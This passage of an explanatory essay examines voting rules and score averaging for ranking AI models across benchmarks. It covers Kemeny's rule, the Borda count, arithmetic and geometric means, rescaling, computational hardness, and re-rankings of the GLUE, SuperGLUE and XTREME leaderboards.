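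Kemeny's rule avoids this problem by comparing whole rankings. For the group of two, it selects the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C. For the cycle, it selects the three rankings that make up the cycle. The only ranking selected for both groups is A, B, C, which is also the Kemeny ranking of all five.

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) cites this theorem in support of Kemeny's rule for language benchmarks, but misstates two of its conditions. It describes neutrality as indifference to the order of the tasks, which is a different condition. It describes consistency as the requirement that if two groups of tasks each rank one system above another, the combined set must as well. Kemeny's rule does not have that property. The Kemeny ranking of the nine benchmarks puts L1 above L3. So would the Kemeny ranking of five additional benchmarks, if three ranked the systems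 L2, L1, L3 and two ranked them L2, L3, L1. But for all fourteen benchmarks together, L2 comes first and L1 ties with L3.

The two rules compare as follows on the properties that Boehmer and colleagues list.

| Property | Kemeny | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the first or last model leaves the other models in order | Yes | No |
| Two groups with the same ranking keep it when combined | Yes | Yes |
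| Two groups with the same leader keep it when combined | No | Yes |
| A Condorcet winner comes first | Yes | No |
| If most benchmarks have the same ranking, the result is that ranking | Yes | No |
| Near-copies of a model make no difference | No | No |

The fifth row is not necessarily an advantage of Kemeny's rule. In the first section's table, four of the seven benchmarks have the order C, B, A, so Kemeny's rule gives that order however the other three rank the models. If those four all tested the same skill, the leaderboard's ranking would depend on that skill alone.

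### The most likely true order

Another argument for Kemeny's rule assumes that the models have a true order and that each benchmark measures it imperfectly. Condorcet thought of votes this way, and Young later showed that the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order under Condorcet's model of voting (recounted in Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024, *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*).

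Suppose that each benchmark puts each pair of models in the right order with probability p, that p is more than one half and the same for every pair and every benchmark, and that all errors are independent. With n models and m benchmarks there are N = m × n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. If r is the true order, K(r) of them are wrong and the rest are right, so the likelihood of the results is

p^(N − K(r)) × (1 − p)^K(r).

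Each additional disagreement multiplies this by (1 − p)/p, which is less than one, so the likelihood is greatest when K(r) is smallest, whatever the value of p. Independent errors could also make a single benchmark's comparisons cyclic, which cannot happen when models are ranked by score, but excluding those cases does not change which order is most likely. For the nine benchmarks, if p is 0.6, the order L1, L2, L3 is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times as likely as the runner-up.

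The assumptions are strong. A benchmark is surely less likely to put two models in the wrong order when they are far apart than when they are close. A later section discusses whether errors are independent across benchmarks.

Even if we accept them all, the most likely order need not start with the model most likely to be best. In the first section's table, with p = 0.55 and all six orders equally likely beforehand, the most likely order is C, B, A, but B has a 44% probability of being the best model, against 40% for C and 16% for A. This is because B leads the second and third most likely orders, which have total disagreements of 8 and 9, while the other order that C leads has a total of 12. At p = 0.6, C is just ahead of B, by 47.4% to 46.5%.

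B is the Borda winner, and there is a general reason for this. When p is close to one half, the likelihood of an order falls almost linearly as its total disagreement grows. The average disagreement over all the orders that put a given model first depends on that model only through the number of comparisons it loses. So with very noisy benchmarks, the model with the most Borda points is the one most likely to be the best. This is a reason to use the Borda count when the goal is only to pick the best model from weak evidence, even though there is reason to use Kemeny's rule to find the most likely complete ranking.

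### The case for the Borda count

The Borda count also has an axiomatic case. Suppose an organiser wants a rule that treats all benchmarks alike and all models alike, and that keeps a model in the lead when two groups of benchmarks it leads are combined. Young proved in 1975 that the rules meeting these conditions are exactly the scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking, perhaps with a second set of points to break ties. The organiser then has only to choose the points.

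The mathematician Donald Saari has argued for decades that points should fall in equal steps from each rank to the next, as they do in the Borda count. Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, shows how other choices can go wrong with the example of a patient who ranks surgeons on several criteria and gives a point only for first place. Sue, who is second on every criterion, gets no points and ranks below Pat, who is first for the appearance of his office and last on everything else. Ranking models by how many benchmarks they top has the same weakness.

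Saari favors equal steps mainly because they make the Borda count the natural extension of majority voting between two candidates, since a candidate's Borda total is the number of votes it would collect in all its head-to-head contests. This is why the Borda count never ranks a candidate who loses to every rival above one who beats every rival. Saari reports that no other scoring rule can guarantee this, and that every other scoring rule can produce any inconsistency between a full ranking and the rankings of smaller groups of candidates that the Borda count can. These results are good reasons to prefer the Borda count to other scoring rules, but they don't bear on Kemeny's rule, which isn't a scoring rule.

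Saari has a separate objection to methods that treat pairs of candidates in isolation. Suppose 30 voters rank six candidates. Ten voters rank them Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred. Another ten rank them Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred, Ann. The remaining ten rank them Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred, Ann, Barb.

Fred can win a series of head-to-head votes in which each winner meets the next candidate. Deanna beats Elaine, Connie beats Deanna, Barb beats Connie, Ann beats Barb, and Fred beats Ann. Every winning margin is at least two to one, yet all 30 voters prefer Connie, Deanna and Elaine to Fred. The Borda count puts Connie first with 120 points and Fred last with 30. Saari argues that each head-to-head vote leaves out voters' preferences between the other pairs. Because IIA requires this, he concludes that IIA is the condition at fault in Arrow's theorem.

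Most of this criticism doesn't apply to Kemeny's rule, because it is based on all the pairs together. For these voters its ranking is Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred, Ann. The only pairwise result this reverses is Ann's 20-to-10 win over Barb, and Fred is only fifth. Still, the two rules produce different winners, and Kemeny's rule puts Ann below Fred although ten voters rank her first and only ten rank Barb above her.

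Saari's symmetry argument comes closer to the real disagreement. Dana Mackenzie summarised it in SIAM News in 2000, in a passage quoted on a critic's page, *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*. The argument is that a set of rankings that forms a complete cycle should produce a tie, and so should a ranking paired with its exact reverse. Among methods based on positions or on pairwise comparisons, only the Borda count meets both requirements. In the five-benchmark example above, A and B tie on the group of two, and the other three benchmarks form a complete cycle. The cycle adds three points to each model's Borda score, so A and B remain tied under the Borda count, but any rule that always ranks a Condorcet winner first puts A ahead once the cycle is added.

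Whether that is a defect depends on what the cycle is used as evidence for. It gives no evidence about which model is best, since all three are in the same position, but under Condorcet's model of errors it does give evidence about whole orders. The order A, B, C disagrees with the cycle's three benchmarks on a total of 4 pairs, and B, A, C disagrees on 5, so A, B, C is the more likely of the two.

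Kemeny's rule and the Borda count disagree only when the pairwise margins have a cyclic part. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) separates this part from the rest of the margins and proves that when it is zero, Kemeny's rule gives the Borda ranking. It is zero when A's margin over C always equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. A profile can have a cyclic part without having a majority cycle. In the first section's table, C leads B by 1 and B leads A by 5, but C leads A by 1 instead of 6. The majorities are transitive, but the two rules put different models first.

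The economist Eric Maskin defends the Borda count by weakening IIA. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he argues that IIA usefully prevents vote-splitting, in which a candidate draws support away from a similar one and so hands the election to a third, but is stricter than it needs to be for that purpose. He also argues that it makes a rule insensitive to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Maskin's version requires the order of A and B in the result to stay the same only if each voter keeps them in the same order, with the same number of candidates between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with several axioms that nearly all rules in use satisfy.

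The Borda count meets Maskin's condition because the difference between two models' points on a benchmark depends only on their order and the number of models between them. The condition allows the gap in rank to count as a measure of strength. This is plausible when the set of candidates is fixed, but on a leaderboard it changes all the time. Deleting A from the table in the first section reduces the gap between B and C on two benchmarks, so Maskin's condition allows the leader to change.

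### Computing a Kemeny ranking

The Borda count requires only addition, while Kemeny's rule requires finding the best of all possible orders, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten models and about 2.7 × 10³² for thirty. Some methods avoid checking every order, but the problem is NP-hard. This means that a method guaranteed to solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of models could also be used to solve many other problems for which no such method is known.

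Finding a Kemeny ranking is hard even with few benchmarks, except in the trivial case of two, where each benchmark's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Peters recounts the history. John Bartholdi and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard in 1989. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard for any fixed even number of rankings from four up, and asked whether the same is true for three. Georg Bachmeier and colleagues proved hardness for seven in 2019, which also covers every larger odd number, because adding a ranking and its reverse never changes the Kemeny ranking. In July 2026 Peters proved hardness for three, and so for five, using a proof found by OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model worked for about four hours, building on a proof it had already found for five rankings. Peters then simplified the proof with help from AI models and formalised it for the proof checker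 Lean.

These results concern the worst case, and actual leaderboards are often much easier to compute. If the majorities form no cycle, sorting the models by pairwise majority is enough. If there is a cycle, the search can concentrate on the models in it. If every model in a group beats every model outside it by majority, the whole group must be at the top of the Kemeny ranking. Otherwise some outsider would be immediately above a member of the group, and swapping the two would reduce the ranking's total disagreement with the benchmarks. The computer can therefore rank the group and the remaining models separately.

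For the cases that remain, one can write the problem as an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. For every two models a and b, let x_ab be 1 if the ranking puts a above b and 0 if it does not, and let n_ba be the number of benchmarks that put b above a. The program is to

minimise the sum of n_ba × x_ab over all ordered pairs,

subject to x_ab + x_ba = 1 for every pair,

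and x_ab + x_bc + x_ca ≤ 2 for every three models.

The sum is K(r). The first constraint gives each pair one order, and the second prevents cycles. With 32 models, there are 496 pairs and 9,920 constraints against cycles.

Matteucci, Arzamasov and Böhm (2023), in *A benchmark of categorical encoders for binary classification*, solved a related program to rank 32 ways of turning categories into numbers, using up to 50 datasets. Each ranking took minutes, which is fast enough for a leaderboard that changes once a day, but they left Kemeny's rule out of their replicability tests, which needed many rankings. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) reports exact solutions for real data with up to 30 candidates and notes that the number of votes hardly affects the running time.

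The Kemeny ranking is also easier to find when the input rankings agree. If they are close to one another, an item's place in the Kemeny ranking cannot be far from its average place in the input rankings, which leaves only a few items to consider for each place. *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (Lv, 2014) applies a method based on this fact to rankings of 40 universities.

Boehmer and colleagues point out that even checking whether a published ranking is a Kemeny ranking is hard in the worst case, a difficulty that faster computers do not remove. Outsiders therefore cannot easily audit the result, but they can check a Borda total with a spreadsheet.

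Because the Kemeny ranking takes a lot of computation, some people use the Borda ranking to approximate it. Colombo and colleagues do this, although they call the Kemeny ranking the ideal. They cite a theorem that the Borda ranking's total disagreement is never more than five times the minimum. In the first section's table, that total is 8 and the minimum is 7, so the approximation is close by this measure, but it has a different model in first place.

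A factor of five is a weak guarantee. The worst possible ranking is the reverse of the Kemeny ranking, and its total disagreement is N minus the minimum, where N is the number of comparisons. The guarantee therefore rules out some rankings only if the minimum is below N/6, which means that the benchmarks contradict the Kemeny ranking on fewer than one comparison in six. On the nine benchmarks the minimum is 10 out of 27, so even the worst ranking, at 17, is well within the limit of 50. Other algorithms have better guarantees. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* mentions one with a factor of 8/5 and a scheme that can get arbitrarily close to the minimum but is too slow for practical use.

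### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, developed a method that approximates Kemeny's rule by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also trains neural networks. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and K(r) jumps whenever two models change places. Their method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, therefore gives each model a a numerical rating θ_a and minimises

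the sum of n_ab / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ)) over all ordered pairs,

where n_ab is the number of benchmarks that put a above b, and τ controls how smooth the function is. If a's rating is far above b's, each benchmark that puts a above b adds almost nothing, and each benchmark that puts b above a adds almost 1. When all the ratings are far apart, the sum is therefore close to K(r). The final ranking lists the models by rating.

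Lanctot and colleagues prove that when there is a Condorcet winner, the ratings that minimise this sum give it the highest rating allowed. Elo, the chess rating system that many AI evaluations have borrowed, does not guarantee this. In one of their examples, two votes have the order A, B, C and three have C, A, B. C beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but A has 7 pairwise wins in total and C has 6, so Elo puts A first, as the Borda count would. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts C first. The proof applies to the true minimum, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it because it may stop at another low point of the function.

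They ran the method on 12,680 profiles from PrefLib, a public archive of elections, sports results and other rankings. For the 865 profiles with at most ten alternatives, they also computed the exact Kemeny ranking. When they grouped these profiles by number of alternatives, the two rankings disagreed on an average of 0 to 4.3% of pairs in each group. With ten alternatives the average was 2.3%, or about one of the 45 pairs. Profiles this small don't need an approximation, however, because the exact ranking can be computed. For profiles with more than ten alternatives, they checked only whether the method ranked the Condorcet winner first, where one existed. It did so in 92% to 99% of cases in the groups with 11 to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of cases with more than 500.

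The method's clearest advantage is with incomplete data, which is common on leaderboards because not every model is tested on every benchmark. In simulated tournaments among 20 players, it came closer to the true order than Elo or several voting rules when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. The largest test used 31,049 seven-player games of Diplomacy with 52,958 players. On held-out games, the method's ranking got an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs in a game wrong, against 8.34 for Elo. A random order would get 10.5 wrong on average, so all the methods performed poorly on data this sparse.

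Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) later compared methods in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* by having each one choose which results to collect next and measuring how quickly its ranking improved. Soft Condorcet Optimization did about as well as Elo on synthetic data and significantly better on results from Atari-playing programs. They also found that Elo was consistently reliable in practice, despite its known theoretical failures.

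## What averaging assumes about the scores

Arrow's theorem applies to Kemeny's rule and the Borda count but not to the arithmetic mean, which meets all of Arrow's conditions when we state them for scores instead of rankings. Rofin and colleagues added systems one at a time, in random order, to the leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. When they ranked systems by the mean, adding a new one never changed the order of two already listed.

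But the mean depends on how each benchmark reports its results. Suppose benchmark 7 in the first section's table reports marks out of ten, so A, B and C score 6, 3 and 2 instead of 60, 30 and 20. The models are the same, but their totals over the seven benchmarks are now 470, 473 and 470. B now leads instead of A, which ties with C for last place.

Some leaderboards combine quantities that have no common unit, such as accuracy and response time. Even when both scores are percentages, a point on one benchmark may not be worth the same as a point on another. Gordienko and colleagues note that the mean remains the default on GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, although critics have long objected that improvements on different tasks may not be comparable.

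### Which changes of scale should make no difference

Amartya Sen made the question of units precise in 1970, for measures of people's welfare. In his approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it, the first step is to specify which changes to the numbers preserve their information, as converting centimetres to inches does for lengths. An acceptable rule must give the same ranking before and after any such change. The less information the scores contain, the more changes preserve it, and the fewer rules are acceptable.

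In the table below, s is a model's score on benchmark i. The multipliers a and aᵢ are positive, and a subscript means the value can differ between benchmarks. The last column lists the rules that pass when they must also treat all benchmarks alike and meet the score versions of Arrow's other conditions, with some technical additions.

| What we can compare | Harmless changes to s | Rules that pass |
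|---|---|---|
| Only the order on each benchmark | Any increasing function, separate for each benchmark | None |
| Gaps within a benchmark | aᵢs + bᵢ | None |
| Gaps across benchmarks | as + bᵢ | Arithmetic mean |
| Ratios within a benchmark, for positive scores | aᵢs | Geometric mean |
| Levels across benchmarks | Any increasing function, the same for all | Worst score, median score and similar rules |

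The first row is the case Arrow considered. If a benchmark's scores can be stretched or squeezed in any way that keeps the models in order, a rule can use only the rankings.

In the second row, each benchmark has its own arbitrary unit and zero point. As noted earlier, Sen proved that the impossibility returns in this case, even though the scores still seem to contain much more information than a ranking. On benchmark 5, for example, A's lead over C is four times B's lead over A, whatever the unit. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, gives the reason. Comparing two gaps on one benchmark requires at least three models, but under IIA the rule can use only two models' scores when ranking those two.

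By changing the unit and zero point, we can turn any two scores into any other two numbers in the same order, because a straight line passes through any two points. Dividing the scores on benchmark 7 by 30 and adding 29 turns A's 60 and B's 30 into 31 and 30, so a 30-point lead becomes a one-point lead. Only the order of the pair stays the same, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give a short proof based on this in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*. They also state that if a rule need not treat all benchmarks alike, the only option left is to rank by a single benchmark.

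### When sums and products make sense

Averaging scores, which ranks models in the same order as adding them, is reasonable if a point is worth the same on every benchmark. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) adapted a result of John Milnor's to prove that averaging is then the only rule that satisfies IIA, treats all benchmarks alike, and ranks one model above another whenever it is better on some benchmark and worse on none.

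Suppose that model A scores 70 and 50 on two benchmarks, and model B scores 60 on both. The zero point of each benchmark is arbitrary, so we can subtract 60 from every score on the first and 50 from every score on the second without changing the ranking. A now has 10 and 0, and B has 0 and 10. A rule that treats the two benchmarks alike has to tie them. Models with equal totals therefore tie, and one extra point on either benchmark breaks the tie.

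The mean therefore requires only that a one-point gain be worth the same on every benchmark. A score of 60 can still be better on one benchmark than on another. Roberts notes that weighted sums also pass if some benchmarks can count for more than others, and some leaderboards use weighted means. Choosing a benchmark's unit amounts to choosing its weight. For example, reporting benchmark 7 out of 10 instead of 100 cuts its weight to a tenth. In the first section's table, A leads as long as a point on benchmark 7 counts for more than a fifth of a point on the others.

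Time and energy have a natural zero but an arbitrary unit. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that if scores are positive quantities of this kind and can't be compared across benchmarks, the only continuous rules that respect weak Pareto rank by a weighted product. With equal weights, this is the same as ranking by the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. Equal products tie for much the same reason that equal totals do when ranking by sums. Suppose A scores 8 and 2, and B scores 4 and 4. Changing the units by dividing the first benchmark's scores by 4 and the second's by 2 gives A 2 and 1, and B 1 and 2, so a rule that treats the benchmarks alike must tie A and B.

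Changing the unit of benchmark 7 multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so A stays first whatever the unit:

| Rule and scale | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, all in percent | 74.9 | 71.4 | 69.7 | A, B, C |
| Arithmetic mean, benchmark 7 out of ten | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | B, then A and C tied |
| Geometric mean, all in percent | 74.5 | 68.3 | 64.1 | A, B, C |
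| Geometric mean, benchmark 7 out of ten | 53.7 | 49.1 | 46.1 | A, B, C |

This solution works only for positive scores. Suppose benchmark 7 has four answer options per question, so guessing earns 25%. If we set zero at that level, C's score is −5 and the product of its seven scores is negative. Weymark and Tsui show that if scores can be negative, only ranking by a single benchmark passes. Nebel's *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (2023) gives a simpler proof. It starts from the fact that changing the units of two benchmarks can turn scores of 1 and −100 into 100 and −1. A rule that ignores units must therefore rank models with these two pairs of scores on the same side of a model that scores zero on everything.

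The table's last row assumes that a score of 60 means the same level of performance on every benchmark, but not that gaps are comparable. Blackorby and Bossert report that the rules that meet the conditions under this assumption sort each model's scores and rank models by the score in a fixed position, such as the lowest or the median. Ranking by lowest score gives A, B, C, and ranking by median gives C, B, A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, which needs only a meaningful pass mark for each benchmark. This rule ranks models by how many benchmarks they fail and uses a fixed benchmark to break ties.

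Some philosophers, including Nebel, doubt that a rule must give the same result after every harmless change of scale. For example, an organiser could define a rule for percentages and convert any other scores before applying it. The ranking would then no longer depend on the unit in which a benchmark reports. But the organiser would still have to defend the choice of percentages, since it fixes how much each benchmark counts.

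### Rescaling by the models on the list

A common way to put benchmarks on one scale is to give the best model on each benchmark a 1 and the worst a 0, and to place the others in proportion between them:

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

*TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, rescales the scores on each competition so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 before it builds its overall leaderboard. Applied to the first section's table, the same rescaling gives A 0, B 1/3 and C 1 on benchmarks 1 to 4, A 0.8, B 1 and C 0 on benchmarks 5 and 6, and A 1, B 0.25 and C 0 on benchmark 7. The means are 0.57 for C, 0.51 for B and 0.37 for A, reversing the order by raw scores. A's 40-point lead over C on benchmark 7 now counts the same as C's three-point lead over A on benchmark 1.

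Both the unit and the zero point cancel out of the fraction, so this method gives the same ranking whatever scale each benchmark uses. It also returns a complete ranking, respects weak Pareto and has no dictator. By Sen's theorem, it must therefore violate IIA, and it does so because the highest and lowest scores depend on which models are on the list. For example, suppose a weak model D joins, with 40 on each of benchmarks 1 to 4 and the same scores as C on the rest.

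| Models listed | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | – | C, B, A |
| A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0 | A, B, C, D |

Adding D reverses the order of the other three models, even though D doesn't beat any of them on any benchmark. D widens the range of scores on benchmarks 1 to 4 from 3 points to 42, so C's rescaled lead over A on each of them shrinks from 1 to 0.07. The order would also reverse if D had already been on the list with 79 on those four benchmarks and a rerun lowered its scores to 40.

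Averaging ranks instead of scores still makes a model's result depend on which other models are listed, as the Borda count showed. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) ranks image models this way because its tasks use metrics with incompatible scales, some of which measure error.

Fixed endpoints avoid the problem. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes the BIG-Bench method, which uses the same fraction with a lower and an upper bound for each task. The lower bound can be the score from random guessing, but the paper notes that the upper bound can be harder to set. Its own analysis takes the bounds from the lowest and highest scores in random resamples of the results, which again ties the scale to the models tested.

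### The geometric mean and computer speed

Computer engineers have argued about the same choice for forty years. They often divide a machine's running time on each program by that of a reference machine and then average the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean. One of their examples, which Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, reprints, has three processors and two programs. The programs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. X takes 20 and 40 units of time, Y takes 10 and 80, and Z takes 40 and 20. The arithmetic means of the ratios, where lower is faster, are:

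| Reference | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Y | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Z | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

Each processor looks fastest when it is the reference. The geometric mean puts Y first, X second and Z third whichever one we choose.

Smith objects that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because the ultimate measure of a computer is the time it needs for a given amount of work. On this workload, X takes 28 units on average, Z takes 32 and Y takes 38, so Y is the slowest processor even though the geometric mean ranks it fastest. In another of Smith's examples, one computer needs 1 second and 1,000 seconds for two programs, and another needs 10 and 100. Their geometric means are equal, although the first takes about nine times as long in total. Smith recommends adding up the times before dividing by the reference, and acknowledges that Fleming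 and Wallace had already made the same point about raw times.

Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the choice depends on what the user wants to improve. Total time is the right measure if a second saved is worth the same on every program, and the geometric mean is right if a 10% improvement is. Nematallah recommends the geometric mean for suites whose programs have no natural weights, and thinks Smith went wrong by assuming that the user runs the programs one after another. The real disagreement seems to be over whether a suite represents a particular workload, in which case totals matter, or a collection of separate tests.

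Some AI benchmarks have adopted the geometric mean for quantities with a natural zero. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses it to combine energy use on seven benchmarks, so that changing the number of questions on one of them does not affect the ranking. Ranking by total energy instead gave almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.985 to 0.995. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, rank forecasting models by the geometric mean of their errors relative to a simple baseline, and cite Fleming and Wallace. If a model has twice the baseline's error on one task and half of it on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, the same as the baseline's, whereas the arithmetic mean is 1.25.

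Other benchmarks still average ratios arithmetically. *1GC-7RC* (2026) gives AI agents seven research tasks and averages their percentage improvements over a baseline. A point on a task where the baseline scores 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a point on a task where it scores 50. Doubling a score counts as a 100% improvement, but halving an error counts as only 50%.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which combines three measures of how efficiently organisations use AI, avoids this by replacing very low values with a floor of 10⁻⁹. The floor has a negligible effect on other scores, but if the measures run from 0 to 1, an organisation with one zero can get no more than 0.001 overall. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, it could get up to 0.01.

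### What a percentage point is worth

For accuracy, the counterpart to total running time is the share of a user's questions that a model answers correctly. A mean of the benchmark scores equals that share if the user's questions are a mixture of the kinds on the seven benchmarks and the weights match the mixture. One point is then worth the same on an easy benchmark as on a hard one. In the first section's table, A is the best choice for a user if more than one question in 31 resembles those on benchmark 7 and the rest are spread evenly over the other six. This is a good argument for the arithmetic mean, provided that the benchmarks represent the user's questions and every right answer is worth the same.

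The argument for averaging is less convincing if the leaderboard is meant to measure ability or progress. Zhang and Hardt point out that improvements come more easily on some tasks than on others, so progress on the easier tasks raises the mean more. Points are also unequal because guessing earns 50% on true-or-false questions, 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing on open questions.

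Subtracting the guessing level cannot change the ranking by the arithmetic mean, because it lowers every model's score on that benchmark by the same amount. Dividing by the remaining range can change it, because it gives benchmarks different weights. With an upper bound of 100, each point counts double on a true-or-false benchmark and 1.33 times on one with four options. Subtraction can change the ranking by the geometric mean, because it changes the ratios between scores. If benchmark 7 has four options, A's 60 and B's 30 are 35 and 5 points above guessing, so a ratio of 2 to 1 becomes 7 to 1.

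A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that they have little room to improve. Going from 96% to 98% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 52% removes only 4% of them. Suppose that model X scores 98 and 50 on two benchmarks and model Y scores 96 and 52. Their arithmetic means are equal. Y has the higher geometric mean score, 70.7 to 70.0, but X has the lower geometric mean error rate, 10.0 to 13.9. Scores and error rates each have a natural zero, and the geometric mean can rank models differently depending on which we use. Item response theory, which a later section covers, instead estimates a common scale from the results.

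A saturated benchmark, on which all the models score between 96 and 98, hardly affects a ranking by arithmetic mean. Rescaling so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 stretches that two-point difference to the full range, even if it is mostly due to chance. On a benchmark with 200 questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the three-point gap between A and C that puts C first after rescaling.

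## Public leaderboards re-ranked under other rules

Most of the tables so far were invented to make the rules disagree. Several studies have instead taken published scores and changed only the rule. They usually report the result as Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Without ties,

τ = 1 − 2 × (Kendall distance) / (number of pairs of models).

The value of τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they put half of the pairs in opposite order.

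### GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME

The best-known studies date from before 2025. They use benchmark collections such as GLUE and SuperGLUE, which can't distinguish between current models, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

Colombo and colleagues re-ranked GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, which tests language systems in many languages. They used the Borda count as a stand-in for Kemeny's rule. The last column follows from the formula for τ.

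| Collection | Systems | τ between Borda and the mean | Shared top 5 | Shared top 10 | Pairs reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | 0.92 | 4 | 8 | 220 of 5,460 |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | 0.91 | 4 | 9 | 12 of 276 |
| XTREME | 15 | 0.82 | 4 | 9 | 9 of 105 |

On each of the three leaderboards, the system ranked first by the mean was also first by the Borda count. The largest change near the top was on XTREME, where PolyGlot fell from third by the mean to sixth by the Borda count. Its mean was 80.6, and the three systems that overtook it had means of 80.6, 80.3 and 79.4. PolyGlot finished one Borda point behind the fifth-placed system.

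A high τ over a long list can hide changes like this. Most pairs on a list of 105 systems are far apart, so almost any sensible rule will order them the same way. People who consult a leaderboard mostly care about the few systems at the top, where the scores are close.

Colombo and colleagues found much larger disagreements on nine datasets of machine-written text, such as summaries and translations, where automatic metrics score every text. They compared the mean with two versions of the Borda count. The one-level version adds up a system's points over all texts and metrics. The two-level version makes a Borda ranking for each metric, then combines these rankings. On eight of the nine datasets, each of the three methods ranked a different system first.

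These results should be treated with caution because the two versions of the Borda count agreed surprisingly little, with a τ of only −0.08 to 0.28. If every metric scores the same texts, a system's one-level total is the sum of its totals on each metric. The two-level version differs only in turning those totals into ranks before adding them, and that step alone seems unlikely to make the two rankings almost unrelated.

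### Voting rules and the human baseline

Rofin and colleagues tried more rules on smaller lists, with 30 systems from GLUE and 22 from SuperGLUE. Besides the Borda count, they used four rules that have not come up yet or have come up only in passing:

- Plurality ranks systems by the number of tasks on which they come first.
- Dowdall's rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.
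- Copeland's rule takes the number of rivals a system beats by pairwise majority and subtracts the number that beat it.
- Minimax ranks systems by their heaviest defeat in a pairwise comparison, with the lightest first.

The Borda count agreed closely with the mean at both ends of the list. On GLUE, the two rules had the same top three, top seven and bottom seven. On SuperGLUE, they had the same top five and bottom seven. Copeland's rule also kept the mean's top three on GLUE, but only three of its top five.

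The rules differed more in how many ties they produced and in how often adding a new system changed the existing order. For the second difference, each of 50 runs started with a random pair of systems and added others one at a time. The table gives the average number of additions per run that changed the order.

| Rule | Tied systems, GLUE | Tied systems, SuperGLUE | Additions that changed the order, GLUE | Additions that changed the order, SuperGLUE |
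|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borda count | 0 | 1 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Copeland | 6 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | 21 | 17 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | 25 | 17 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

Under the Borda count, about 8 of the 28 additions on GLUE changed the order, so its violations of IIA are common in practice. Copeland's rule also violates IIA, but did so about a third as often. The low counts for minimax are less impressive because it ties most of the systems, which leaves few differences in rank that could change. Plurality ties many systems because most don't come first on any task.

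The GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards both include a row for human test-takers. On GLUE, humans came fifteenth by the mean but second under plurality and Dowdall's rule, because they had the best results on several tasks and these two rules reward first places heavily. Copeland's rule moved them up ten places from their rank by the mean, into a tie with two systems. On SuperGLUE, humans were fourth by the mean but first under plurality, Dowdall's rule and Copeland's rule.

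Researchers often described GLUE as saturated, partly because systems had overtaken the human baseline. Fourteen systems ranked above it by mean score, but only one did under plurality. The plurality result doesn't make GLUE more useful for comparing current models.

SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner among the 22 systems because of a tie at the top, not a cycle. Neither the human baseline nor a system called ERNIE lost to any rival by pairwise majority, so neither can have beaten the other.

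The rule mattered much less on VALUE, a collection of 11 video-and-language tasks. Rofin and colleagues left out the human baseline, which had missing scores, and ranked the remaining six systems. One system came first on nine tasks, and every rule ranked it first overall. The rules also gave the same second and third place, except for minimax, which tied those two systems.

### Changing the weights as well as the rule

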